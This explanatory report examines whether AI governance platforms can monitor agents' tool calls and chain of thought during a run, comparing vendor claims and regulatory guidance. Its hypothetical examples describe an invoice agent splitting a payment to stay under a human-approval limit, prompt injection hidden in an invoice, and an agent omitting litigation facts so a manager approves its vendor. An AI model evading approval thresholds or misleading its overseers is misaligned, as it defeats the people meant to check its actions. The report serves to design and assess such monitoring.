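# Monitoring AI agents' reasoning in real time, and whether horizontal governance platforms can do it

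## What an agent does during a run and what a monitor can read

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and using tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle payments. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's steps and, where possible, its written reasoning. It checks whether the agent is breaking a policy, so that a person or a program can step in when the work goes wrong. This is difficult because a harmful outcome can arise from steps that each complied with the rules.

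Organisations that run many AI systems often track them with a horizontal governance platform, a product that holds the inventory, risk assessments, policies and evidence for all of them, whatever their use or sector. These platforms grew out of the oversight of static models, such as credit-scoring models, which turn inputs into a number. Critics claim that the platforms therefore cannot monitor an agent's reasoning while it works. Whether the critics are right depends on what readable record an agent produces as it works and how soon someone has to read it.

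### One run, step by step

For example, a manufacturer might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. The model inside the agent comes from a provider, the company that supplies the model or agent. A run is one execution of a task, from the instruction to the last step. In one run, the agent must handle an invoice for €18,400, and the manufacturer's rules require a person to approve any payment above €10,000.

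The run begins with an instruction. Part of it is permanent (the payment rules) and part is the day's task (paying the invoices due this week). A trace, the recorded steps of a run, can hold both. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives developers a common format for recording what their software does. Its *Gen AI* lists one standard field for the permanent instructions and another for the messages that the model receives. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which covers the creation and calling of agents, makes both fields opt-in. The only fields that developers must always fill in are the kind of operation and the name of the provider. A trace can therefore follow the convention fully and still lack the agent's instructions. These conventions still have the status "Development".

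Next the model writes its chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer or an action. Here it might note that the amount exceeds the limit, that payment is due today and that it needs the supplier's bank details. This text is the most direct clue to why the agent takes a step, but it is also the part least certain to reach a monitor. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used for reasoning, but this measures only how much the model wrote.

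Vendors also use "reasoning" loosely. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* describes records that capture an agent's "reasoning steps, tool calls, and external interactions", but the sample applications it links to collect prompts and responses. A product advertised as capturing "reasoning steps" may give the buyer a list of the agent's actions without its chain of thought. The provider largely determines whether a deployer can obtain the chain of thought at all.

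The agent may then make a plan: look up the invoice, confirm the bank account, pay, and inform bookkeeping. Some agents write the plan as ordinary output, which is recorded in the trace with the other messages. If the plan is only in the chain of thought, a monitor that can't read that text has to infer the plan from the steps that follow.

A tool call is a request by the agent to software outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. The agent queries the accounting database with the invoice number as its argument, and the database returns the amount, the supplier and an account number. Traces can be most detailed for tool calls. OpenTelemetry has fields for the tool's name, arguments and result, and for the full list of tools available to the agent. A monitor can read the payee and the amount from the arguments of a payment call before any money moves.

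The result also matters because it is added to the model's input and can affect every later step. If a fraudster has hidden an instruction to change the bank account in the text of the invoice (an attack known as prompt injection), a monitor that reads the result can find the instruction before the agent acts on it.

The agent now sends a message asking a second agent, which manages supplier records, to confirm the account. The second agent has its own instruction, chain of thought and tool calls, so a monitor has to join both agents' records to follow the payment. OpenTelemetry's identifiers for agents and conversations help with this, but the linking isn't automatic. Developers who use Google Cloud's remote tool servers, for instance, have to configure their application to pass along the trace's context before those servers can add their own steps to the trace.

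Since €18,400 is above the limit, the agent's payment call triggers a request for human approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with its software kit, describes how this pause works. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and returns the pending call with a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the same run then resumes from the saved state, even if much later. The reviewer can see which tool the agent wants to call and with what arguments. The deployer decides whether to also show the reviewer the invoice, the second agent's reply or the chain of thought.

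Content can also be lost before it is stored. Google Cloud's logging service discards log entries larger than 256 KiB and truncates individual fields that exceed their own limits. Google recommends keeping prompts and responses in a separate store, where a deployer can also delete individual conversations. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, arguments and results may contain sensitive information, and it lets developers offer ways to filter or truncate the messages. A monitor that can read only the trace may therefore see that a step occurred but not what it contained.

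Now suppose the agent splits the invoice into two payments of €9,200. Both are below the limit, so nobody receives a request for approval, and a rule that checks each payment separately allows both. A stateful rule, which takes earlier steps into account, can add up payments with the same invoice number and block the second, but only after the agent has made the first. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might have detected the idea of splitting the invoice before the agent made either payment.

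That head start is useful only if the text is a good guide to the agent's behaviour. Researchers use "faithfulness" for the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer or action, and "monitorability" for how well a monitor can predict a given behaviour from the material it is allowed to read. A chain of thought that omits half of what led to the split payment is not fully faithful, but it might still contain enough for a monitor to predict the payment.

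### When a verdict counts as real time

Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or brings in a human. The definition doesn't include a deadline, which a usable test needs. The monitor should reach its verdict before the agent's next consequential step takes effect.

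Two of the factors in the same report, an action's stakes and its reversibility, determine which steps are consequential. Its examples of irreversible actions include making financial transactions, deleting data and sending communications. For the invoice agent, looking up a record is fairly harmless, but paying is consequential. The remaining factor is affordances, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that has lasting memory and freely chooses its tools can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed workflow, and it needs more layers of control.

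By this test, how quickly a monitor must work to count as real time depends on when the action takes effect. If the bank sends payments in a batch at five o'clock, a monitor that starts at noon and takes ten minutes is in time, but if the payment is instant, a verdict two seconds later is too late.

A monitor can work at three moments. Inline monitoring holds a step until the monitor has given its verdict. In OpenAI's software kit, developers can attach checks that run before and after every call to a tool, and the first check can reject the call. Holding a step meets the test by design, but it delays the agent. Developers must also decide what happens when no verdict comes. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means blocking the action if the review times out.

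A monitor can also run while the agent keeps working, and stop the run if it finds a problem. OpenAI offers this option for checks on the incoming request, and recommends it where speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Whether such a monitor meets the test depends on whether it recognises the problem before the agent's next harmful action. Suppose it needs five seconds after the first payment to recognise the split invoice, and the agent makes the second payment eight seconds after the first. The monitor can stop the second payment of €9,200, but the first €9,200 has already been paid.

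Review after a run uses the finished trace. It comes too late to stop an instant payment, though the company may still get the money back. Its strength is that a reviewer can compare several hundred runs and find drift, a departure from the agent's established behaviour for the same goal, which no single run would reveal. An auditor who asks in December why a payment went out in June also depends on the saved trace.

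A deployer can use all of these together. Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before actions, during execution and across steps, reasoning that no single control catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

A check's placement matters as well as its timing. In OpenAI's kit, the check on incoming requests runs only for the first agent in a chain, and the check on outputs runs only for the agent that produces the final output. Neither would cover the supplier-records agent in the invoice run. For such workflows, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

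### The purpose of static-model governance

Under static-model governance, an organisation approves a model or use case and reviews it periodically, assuming that its behaviour is stable between reviews. The organisation usually also keeps an inventory of models and model cards (short documents in which a developer states a model's intended use, test results and known limits), validates models before use, and runs statistical checks on their inputs and outputs.

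The standard historical example comes from US bank supervision. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Banks used such models to grant credit, value positions and work out how much capital they needed. The agencies worried that an estimate might be wrong, and that a bank might use a sound estimate for a purpose it did not suit.

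The controls address that worry. People with no stake in the result were generally expected to validate each model, doing as much of the work before first use as the model's risk called for. Banks were expected to keep a firm-wide inventory of each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, validation dates and expected period of validity. They were also expected to review every model at least once a year and to compare forecasts with what happened (back-testing). For example, a value-at-risk model forecasts a loss that a trading desk should exceed on only a small share of days, and the bank counts the days on which the desk lost more.

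Calling all this "static" is slightly unfair, because the agencies wanted monitoring to begin when a model went into production and to continue periodically, as often as its nature and risk required. They also told banks to study the cases in which staff overrode a model. The main difference from agent monitoring is what gets checked. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that the purpose of back-testing "is to test the model, not individual forecast values," whereas a monitor that follows the invoice agent has to judge each payment.

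Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that the inventory itself is a poor fit for agents. An agent's purpose can change when someone edits its prompt outside the formal change process. Its inputs include documents and other agents' outputs that nobody could have listed at registration, and its outputs include actions. Its validation can go out of date when the provider updates the underlying model. The invoice agent's entry might read "pays supplier invoices, approval above €10,000, last validation in March", and it would read the same on the day the agent split the invoice. This is a good argument against relying on an inventory alone, but it leaves open whether the product that keeps the inventory could also take in traces.

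The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC withdrew its own version the same day. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover. The agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

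In October, unnamed sources told Reuters that US regulators were asking banks how they monitor and approve agents' actions and how they can shut agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework is Bulletin 2026-54, and the matters it lists for banks to consider include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. It creates no new requirements for banks. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports the OCC's view that point-in-time validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or modifications by third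 parties.

The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, which corresponds to holding the step. A human "on the loop" watches a system that operates independently and can intervene, which corresponds to watching alongside. By late 2026, the supervisors who wrote the classic text on governing static models had replaced it, and one of them had begun to describe oversight during the run without requiring it.

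### Horizontal platforms and four positions

"Horizontal" here means across all systems, functions and sectors, though the term has no settled definition in this market. A single horizontal product holds entries for the invoice agent, the model that screens job applicants and the customer chatbot, while a specialised product might serve only model risk teams in banks. The label describes how many systems a product covers. It doesn't indicate whether the product receives anything from an agent during a run, so two horizontal platforms can differ on the point in dispute.

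Critics say that horizontal platforms miss what agents decide during a run because the platforms rely on registers and periodic reviews. Defenders reply that an organisation needs a common base of inventory, policy and evidence, that these platforms are the right base, and that they are adding run-time monitoring. Some people want monitors to check only actions, since a wrong payment does the same damage whatever the agent wrote beforehand. Others want monitors to read the plans and the chain of thought, where a harmful intention may show before the agent acts.

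## The case that governance platforms miss what agents decide

The critics base their argument on four mismatches between how governance platforms work and how agents cause harm. These concern what a platform governs, when it checks, what evidence it keeps, and whether its checks take earlier steps into account.

### Four mismatches

A platform's basic record describes a model or a use case, rather than the individual runs in which harm happens. One inventory entry covers every run of the invoice agent, including the run in which it splits a payment. According to Narayanan and Nagaraj, an inventory records what a system is, but what matters about an agent is what it is doing and what it connects to.

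Timing is another problem, because an organisation may review a use case once a year while an agent can finish a run in seconds. *Agentic AI Governance Risk and Controls for Business Leaders*, a guide from the management consultancy Bain, describes most companies' controls for generative AI as "documents and meetings". Bain thinks intake assessments and review boards help but can't keep up with hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day.

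Governance platforms have traditionally collected attestations as evidence, in which a responsible person states that a test took place or a control exists. The manufacturer's head of finance could truthfully attest that every payment above €10,000 needs approval, even on the day the agent split the invoice, because neither payment exceeded €10,000. A trace would show both payments. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that a bank with an outdated inventory can't truthfully attest that it governs its agents, even if every agent happens to behave well.

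The remaining mismatch is memory. The split invoice passes any rule that judges each request without considering earlier ones, so even a platform that monitors every tool call inline, as the agent works, could let both payments through.

### Five tests from Forrester

In August 2026 Leslie Joseph, an analyst at the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, published five tests for agent controls in *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* He starts by observing that most companies control an agent's credentials, log its tool calls and send risky actions to a human approver. He considers these controls useful, but better suited to software that follows instructions than to agents.

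One of his examples closely resembles the split invoice. A company caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, each of which passes the check. A stateful rule can catch this whatever the agent's reason for splitting the payment. Joseph himself describes having the software that runs the payment process tie the payment to an invoice number and accept that number only once, however many processes the agent starts. He notes that this "does not require understanding the agent's plan at all", but it does require a reliable invoice number. If the agent can enter a different reference for each transfer, the software will treat them as five unrelated payments.

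Another agent has permission to open individual customer records for support purposes. It retrieves 200 records through separate permitted queries and compiles them into a segmented customer database, a bulk export that no individual user is allowed to make. A monitor could count the records and stop the agent at a limit, but the limit is hard to set because a busy support agent may have good reason to open 200 records in a day. A rule that also considers where the data goes would raise fewer false alarms, since it could flag 200 lookups followed by one large new file without flagging 200 lookups followed by 200 replies to customers.

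Joseph also describes a company that allows each customer to be contacted once a day. Five agents, each managing a different product line, contact the same customer on the same day. Each agent stays within its own limit, but the customer receives five messages. Reading the agents' reasoning would probably not help, because this can happen without any of them intending anything improper or even knowing about the others. A shared count for each customer would help, but a monitor attached to a single agent can't keep one, so this example favours products that cover many agents.

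Adding up an agent's actions doesn't help when the agent misleads the person who is supposed to check it. In Joseph's example, an agent must get a procurement manager to approve its choice of vendor. It reports that its preferred vendor has the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company. It omits pending litigation and a failed quality audit in the previous quarter, and the manager approves. A monitor could compare the facts the agent retrieved with those it passed on, but it would have to judge which facts mattered to the decision. The company could require every referral to mention litigation and audits, but that rule would cover only what someone thought of in advance. If the agent never looked for lawsuits, the trace won't reveal that any exist, and the monitor will need its own source of information.

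The remaining test concerns the agent's goal. A user asks for the cheapest cloud hosting provider that meets the compliance requirements. The agent finds that some providers are much harder to move to than others, and it begins to give more weight to speed. It recommends a provider that costs 40% more but deploys faster. The agent had permission for every step and source, and the recommendation is defensible, but it doesn't answer the user's question. To notice this, a monitor has to compare the agent's work with the original instruction. It may not need the chain of thought, since the instruction, the prices the agent found and the final recommendation would reveal the problem. But the chain of thought might reveal it sooner, while the agent is still changing its priorities.

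A monitor could therefore detect three of the five failures, at least in principle, by adding up actions across requests or agents. Only the selective referral and the drifting recommendation require it to interpret what the agent said or was trying to achieve. All five are thought experiments. Joseph names no vendor and reports no results from testing a product on them.

Joseph sorts vendors into six approaches and finds a limitation in most of them. Some vendors have a person model the process in advance, with constraints that stay fixed while the agent works. Others have their own software make the plan and give the agent one approved step at a time, which in Joseph's view reduces the agent to "a glorified function call". Others check the agent's plan before it starts, but that check is reliable only while the agent keeps to the plan. Vendors that control credentials and connections can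 deny an agent a tool, and those that manage agents' identities can limit its standing permissions, but neither can control how the agent uses the access it is allowed to have. A few vendors score each session for drift as it happens and can stop the run.

Joseph concludes that no single vendor offers complete agent governance and advises companies to combine products. He also calls the cases in his tests "currently unsolved", which is hard to reconcile with the invoice-number method he describes for the split payment.

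His criticism covers far more than governance platforms. A company can have credentials, logs and approval steps without owning such a platform, so if a horizontal platform failed his tests, most other products on the market would too. And Forrester's *The No Regrets AI Investment Agenda* calls an inventory of agents "still foundational", because a company needs to know which agents it has and who is accountable for them.

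### The inventory as a ledger

Narayanan and Nagaraj criticize the inventory itself, which they call a "passive ledger". They argue that adding columns for an agent's tools and the other agents it depends on would not fix this, because people would still update the columns at periodic reviews, and an agent's tools, connections and reasoning can all change between reviews.

They also describe a change that tests on outputs would miss. A credit agent keeps approving 73% of applications, so its results look normal, but its reasons have shifted in a way that someone could exploit with carefully designed applications.

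The proposed remedy is to make the inventory part of the system that runs the agents. An agent can't run unless the inventory lists it as validated. When an agent fails a test, the software blocks every agent that relies on its output, directly or through other agents. In a simulation with 17 invented agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it, and the other ten kept running. The blocking rule guarantees this result, so the simulation doesn't show how hard it would be for a bank to keep the map of dependencies accurate.

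To follow the agents' reasoning, the software would turn the chain of thought from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. For the riskiest agents, the average over at least 500 validation runs gives a reference vector g. The average over the most recent runs, 100 in the simulation, gives a current vector p. The drift score is

D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

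The score is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it rises as they diverge. For the riskiest agents in the simulation, the alarm threshold was about 0.02.

Because the score compares averages, a single bad run hardly affects it. Suppose that 99 runs match the reference exactly and the reasoning in one run points at a right angle to it. The score would be about 0.00005, roughly 1/400 of the alarm threshold. In this simplified case, about 17 of the 100 runs would have to depart in the same direction to reach the threshold. Even then, an agent only slightly above the threshold keeps running during human review, which can take up to two days in the riskiest group.

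The method might detect a gradual change in an agent's reasoning, but it would not stop the invoice agent from splitting one invoice. Narayanan and Nagaraj used synthetic vectors, so they have not yet shown that the score works on real chains of thought. They also propose a faster check that compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's permanent instructions with the registered version at the start of every run. It would suspend the agent if someone had changed its instructions without approval, but the invoice agent could split an invoice without any such change.

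Their proposal is still an inventory, one that would send every change of status to the bank's existing inventory database. The argument therefore counts against registers that people update from time to time, but not against a governance platform that receives information from agents' runs.

The practice they criticise also no longer fully reflects official guidance, which the Federal Reserve revised three months before they published in July 2026. The new guidance tells banks to consider interactions and dependencies among models when they assess their overall risk. It leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for agents through its own risk management, so a bank can't cite it as the reason for relying on a yearly ledger to govern them.

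### Rules that travel with the agent

Mavračić makes the broadest version of this argument in *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He writes that inventories, risk registers, checklists and central governance platforms stop at the level of the organisation and "never reach the AI itself". He argues that central platforms can't enforce a rule when an agent makes a decision, because they are outside its reasoning loop. He expects central oversight to collapse when one agent starts ten others, or when thousands of agents work across many devices and countries.

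His main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026. People run it on their own hardware, connect it to messaging apps, and let it manage calendars and execute commands. An employer's governance platform may have no connection to such an agent. The example is less relevant to the invoice agent, because its payments go through a system that the manufacturer controls. A platform outside the agent's reasoning loop can still enforce a rule in time if a check in that system holds the payment.

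Mavračić wants each agent to carry executable rules that allow, block or escalate an action according to live conditions. For a device that decides at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin, the rules might stop a risky dose and alert a clinician. This seems sensible for a device that can't wait for a distant server. It works less well for the five agents that contact the same customer, since each could obey its own rules and the customer could still hear from all five. They would need a shared record of who had contacted whom. Mavračić expects agents to coordinate, but he doesn't explain how they would keep such a record or who would check it.

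He names no governance product and reports no test of one. He also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. A version of the article on his company's website, *Governing AI That Actually Listens*, discloses that the company develops Policy Cards, a governance layer of the kind he recommends.

### The age of the criticised products

Of these critics, only Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, name specific governance platforms. They worked in AI governance at the British bank Barclays but wrote in a personal capacity. In their survey of earlier work, they say that enterprise platforms rely on "static risk assessment inadequate for emergent runtime behaviors" and cite ModelOp and Holistic AI among the examples. They propose a separate layer that monitors an agent as it runs and can restrict it. Their experiment compared this layer with a combination of developer tracing tools and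 a policy engine, so it provides no evidence about the governance platforms.

The products have also changed since then. The ModelOp launch that Wang and colleagues cite dates from 24 July 2025, when the company announced tools for managing agents throughout their life cycle (ModelOp, 2025). Such tools don't necessarily monitor agents as they run, so "static" may have been a fair description at the time. On 7 April 2026, Holistic AI published *AI That Governs AI* (2026), about software agents that supervise other agents, and it now advertises controls that work while an agent is running (*Runtime Agentic Enforcement*). According to *The Enterprise AI Command Center for Public Sector AI Delivery*, a page from the reseller Carahsoft, customers can approve an agent's limits in ModelOp and enforce them at their AI gateway, the software through which agents' requests pass.

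These sales claims don't establish that either product would pass Joseph's tests, but they do make a description from 2025 weak evidence about the versions on sale in late 2026. Holistic AI also makes the critics' point in its marketing, where *Guardian Agents* describes documentation, reviews and after-the-fact audits as too slow for agents.

### The narrower claim

The critics are right about any product that holds only an inventory, periodic reviews and attestations. Such a product receives no data while an agent runs, so it can't detect a harmful sequence of steps before the damage is done. Connecting it to the agent's tool calls is not enough if it evaluates each call alone. It also has to keep a record across requests and, where several agents can affect the same customer or account, across agents. If the harm comes from what an agent tells a person or from a change in its goal, the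 product also needs a monitor that can interpret the agent's messages and results in light of its instructions.

This claim applies equally to specialised and horizontal products. The critics give no convincing reason why a horizontal platform could not add these capabilities, and none has tested a platform whose vendor claims to have added them.

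## The case for horizontal governance platforms

When the invoice agent sends €9,200 to a supplier, a monitor can't determine from the payment alone whether anything is wrong. It needs a record that the manufacturer uses this agent to pay suppliers, that payments above €10,000 need approval, and whom to alert if the agent gets around that rule. Defenders of horizontal governance platforms argue that someone has to keep this information for every agent, because a monitor can't identify violations without it.

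The same steps can be routine for one agent and a breach for another. A company may want the agent that prepares its annual customer survey to open 200 customer records and combine them into one file, but not want the agent that answers support requests to do so. The difference is the purpose the company approved each agent for, which the tool calls don't show.

Vendors design their inventories to hold this information. Credo AI's *Measurable Trust for Every AI System* describes a registry where each agent has a card listing its purpose, tools, data sources and guardrails, plus a map of the models, tools and other agents it depends on. OneTrust's *Govern AI risk* describes registering each agent with a defined purpose and permitted actions. Holistic AI links each system to its owner and to the policies that apply to it.

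A shared record also helps the people who deal with a failure. After the split payment, security staff need to know which credentials to revoke, an auditor needs to know who approved the agent and when, and the legal department needs to know which other agents use the same payment tool. If each department keeps its own records, the records probably won't match. IBM's *Data and AI trust* promotes a single inventory for product, risk, compliance and security staff. Iyer (2026), in *OneTrust Debuts as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner Magic Quadrant*, similarly argues for keeping approvals, tests and remedies in one audit trail.

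Governance can cover every agent while treating them differently. In May, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) warned that applying uniform governance across agents would lead to failure. OneTrust recommends letting agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own and requiring human authorisation for irreversible decisions. Before a company can decide how to govern an agent, it needs a record of the agent's purpose and access.

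There is weak evidence that platforms help. In a Gartner survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025, those that had deployed an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance (*Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms*, 2026). This may be because well-run companies are more likely to buy one. The survey also predates several of the run-time functions that vendors now advertise, so any benefit it measured probably came mainly from inventories, policies and evidence. It therefore supports the case for a common base more than it rebuts the critics' objections.

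### How Gartner defines the market

Gartner places these platforms within a wider model called AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM). Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a vendor's page about Gartner's research, says the model has four layers of technical capabilities. Two of them, AI governance and AI runtime inspection and enforcement, are new to AI. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* also lists information governance, which includes data classification and access, and the infrastructure that AI runs on. It counts ordinary security software as a further function.

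In this model, the invoice agent's inventory entry belongs to the governance layer, while software that stops a payment belongs to the inspection and enforcement layer. Gartner describes the governance functions as "operating offline", which is close to what the critics say. But Gartner also thinks the two layers are partly consolidating, as Monitaur notes. Its *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* advises companies to have both an inventory and continuous enforcement, since a written policy can't control a system while it operates.

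On 16 June 2026, Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms, a chart that places vendors by ability to execute and completeness of vision. It includes 13 vendors, although Gartner found more than 100 marketing AI governance capabilities, according to Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*. IBM and ServiceNow are among the Leaders, Holistic AI is a Challenger, and OneTrust and Credo AI are Visionaries.

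Gartner's companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), came out a day later. It describes the platforms as designed to "centrally define, approve and enforce responsible AI policies" across use cases, applications and agents, so Gartner expects them to enforce policies. One of the report's 13 critical capabilities is policy management and enforcement. Many of the others concern records and procedures, such as the registry, evidence collection, approvals and the audit trail. None of the 13 is specifically about following an agent's steps or reasoning, though "AI Agent Governance" is one of the report's four use cases.

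The market is still small. In February, Gartner expected companies to spend $492 million on AI governance in 2026. In August, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million for 2026 and $462 million for 2027. Gartner counted AI gateways separately in August, at $251 million for 2026, which may partly explain why its 2026 figure was lower. A company that wants to hold an agent's requests may need a gateway as well as a platform.

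In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2030 insufficient run-time enforcement by governance platforms would cause half of all failures in deploying agents. The announcement gives no method, so the figure deserves little weight. The prediction does show that Gartner considers run-time enforcement part of a platform's job and expects many platforms to do it poorly.

### What vendors claim their products do during a run

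Products from Credo AI, OneTrust, Holistic AI, IBM and ServiceNow differ considerably in what they do while an agent works. The capabilities described below are the vendors' claims, and the same four questions apply to each product.

Holistic AI gives the most detailed account of how a governance platform reads tool calls. A developer adds the company's monitoring software to an agent, and the software checks each tool call before it runs. According to Holistic AI, customers can list allowed tools, forbidden tools and forbidden commands, such as one that deletes every file. They can also restrict which files, databases and credentials an agent can reach. The software scores actions from 0 to 1, and the customer sets one threshold for a warning and another for a block.

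IBM's governance platform is called watsonx.governance. IBM's *Now GA* describes how the platform works with watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's product for building and running agents, to show what happens in each message, tool call and conversation. The main measures are success rates, delays, token use and cost. The invoice agent could look healthy on all of these because both of its payments succeeded.

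Credo AI collects traces and continuously checks them for policy violations, drift and unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't specify which parts of a trace it reads. OneTrust collects signals from the systems where agents run, and offers policy enforcement and audit logs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also advises customers to monitor tool calls.

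None of the five vendors clearly states that its product reads the chain of thought. Holistic AI lists a monitor for the "reasoning chain" behind decisions. APMdigest's *ServiceNow Expands AI Control Tower* describes a function that lets teams see "how agents reason". Either phrase could mean the chain of thought or just the sequence of recorded steps.

IBM's use of the term "faithfulness" can also mislead. The faithfulness score in IBM's *Run-time Monitoring* measures whether an answer is consistent with the documents supplied to the model, not whether a chain of thought is faithful in the researchers' sense.

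Holistic AI claims its platform can both hold an agent's step and report on it afterwards. It says its "Sentinel" agents watch without interrupting, while its "Operative" agents can block a request or shut an agent down.

IBM separates its guardrails from its continuous monitoring. The guardrails hold inputs and outputs while checking them for problems such as personal data, abusive language, attempts to bypass safety rules and irrelevant answers. A payment of €9,200 to a real supplier would raise none of these concerns. The continuous monitoring doesn't hold anything.

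OneTrust's *Runtime Controls* describes software that developers can build into an application to allow, redact or block sensitive data in prompts and outputs. According to its 2026 slides, OneTrust's platform can also push guardrails to connected AI platforms. In that case, the connected platform determines whether a step waits for a verdict.

Credo AI's descriptions of its enforcement are hard to reconcile. The company offers escalation to a human for high-risk actions but lists integration with API gateways for enforcement as "planned", while its *Govern AI Everywhere* advertises "runtime action enforcement". A buyer would need to check whether the product can stop a payment today. ServiceNow advertises live metrics and alerts, which can prompt someone to intervene but don't pause a step on their own.

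To detect that five agents are contacting the same customer, a product needs to keep state across agents, such as a shared count of their messages. Credo AI, OneTrust and Holistic AI offer maps of how agents, tools and data are related. Such a map could show that all five agents can message the customer, but not how many have done so today.

Holistic AI keeps some state within a run. It gives each run a session number and links every action to it, so that staff can reconstruct the sequence. It can also limit the number of calls per minute and cut off a session that uses tokens abnormally fast, but these rules add up calls and tokens instead of euros. Customers can define their own controls, which might let them add up payments for the same invoice, though Holistic AI gives no example of this.

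| Product | Reads tool calls? | Reads the chain of thought? | Holds a step or reports afterwards? | Keeps state across agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | Reads traces; tool calls not stated | Not stated | Evaluates traces and escalates to a human; claims about enforcement conflict | Maps dependencies and claims oversight of interactions; shared counts not stated |
| OneTrust | Enforces policies on MCP connections; details not stated | Not stated | Can block sensitive data in prompts and outputs; other holds depend on connected platforms | Maps relationships; shared counts not stated |
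| Holistic AI | Yes | Monitors a "reasoning chain"; chain of thought not stated | Both; checks tool calls before they run | Links actions within a session; shared counts across agents not stated |
| IBM watsonx.governance | Yes, through watsonx Orchestrate | Not stated | Holds inputs and outputs; holding tool calls not stated | Summarises many agents; shared counts not stated |
| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | Not stated | Shows "how agents reason"; chain of thought not stated | Live alerts; holding not stated | Not stated |

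No independent researcher appears to have published a test of whether any of these products detects a harmful run. Holistic AI reports that Gartner gave it 3.81 out of 5 for agent governance, which put it in the top three. Gartner's scores are analysts' opinions, and they don't measure how many split payments a product would catch, how quickly it would catch them or how often it would stop a legitimate payment. A vendor could provide these figures by publishing its results on cases like Forrester's five tests.

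### A gap of age or of kind

Defenders can reply that the critics are describing products at an early stage. ServiceNow launched its control tower in May 2025, and IBM was adding risk assessments and audit trails for agents at about the same time, according to CIO Dive. Credo AI dates its focus on agents to 2026. Holistic AI (2026) announced in its April newsletter that its controls on agents' tools were available.

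ServiceNow acquired part of what it lacked by buying Traceloop, whose software tracks how agents behave in use and automatically evaluates their performance. News of the deal came out in March 2026. ServiceNow didn't disclose the price, but Digital Today's *ServiceNow acquires Traceloop to close gaps in AI governance* reports that the Israeli outlet Calcalist estimated it at $60–80 million. Constellation Research's *ServiceNow Knowledge 2026* attributes the control tower's continuous monitoring to this acquisition.

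Vendors added these functions in an order that fits their advice to customers. In OneTrust's *0 to Scaled AI Governance Maturity Roadmap* (2026), a company starts with an inventory and reaches run-time enforcement only at the last stage. On this view, a platform without run-time controls is incomplete, and so is the governance programme of a customer who doesn't use them.

Holistic AI is the best example for defenders of horizontal platforms. It sells an inventory for all of a company's AI systems, along with software that checks tool calls before they run. If the software works as described, it would refute the claim that horizontal platforms by nature can't act during a run, but it wouldn't show that most of them do.

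Part of the gap may be deliberate. Credo AI argues that governance and security are separate disciplines, and it assigns run-time traffic inspection to security. It says a governance platform should use signals from security products, because a product that tries to do both will do neither completely. This division of labour is reasonable, but a customer who buys only the governance platform may have nothing that can stop a payment. A newer version of the platform wouldn't help if the vendor intends to leave that job to another product.

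Even a vendor that wants to provide run-time control may be slow to add it. In February 2026, IBM received a request on behalf of the professional services firm EY to let administrators disable any agent or tool in the catalogue at any time, with immediate effect (IBM, *Governed Agentic Catalog Controls for Admin-Enabled, Multi-Tenant Tool and Agent Management*, 2026). IBM listed the request under "Future consideration". The request suggests that at least one large customer found the existing controls inadequate, though it doesn't prove that IBM's customers have no way to stop an agent.

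Product age is therefore a good explanation for the missing controls on tool calls, which vendors have begun to add. It explains the other gaps less well, because vendors have had time to say that their products read the chain of thought or add up actions across agents, but they say so vaguely or not at all.

### Platforms that depend on other systems' traces

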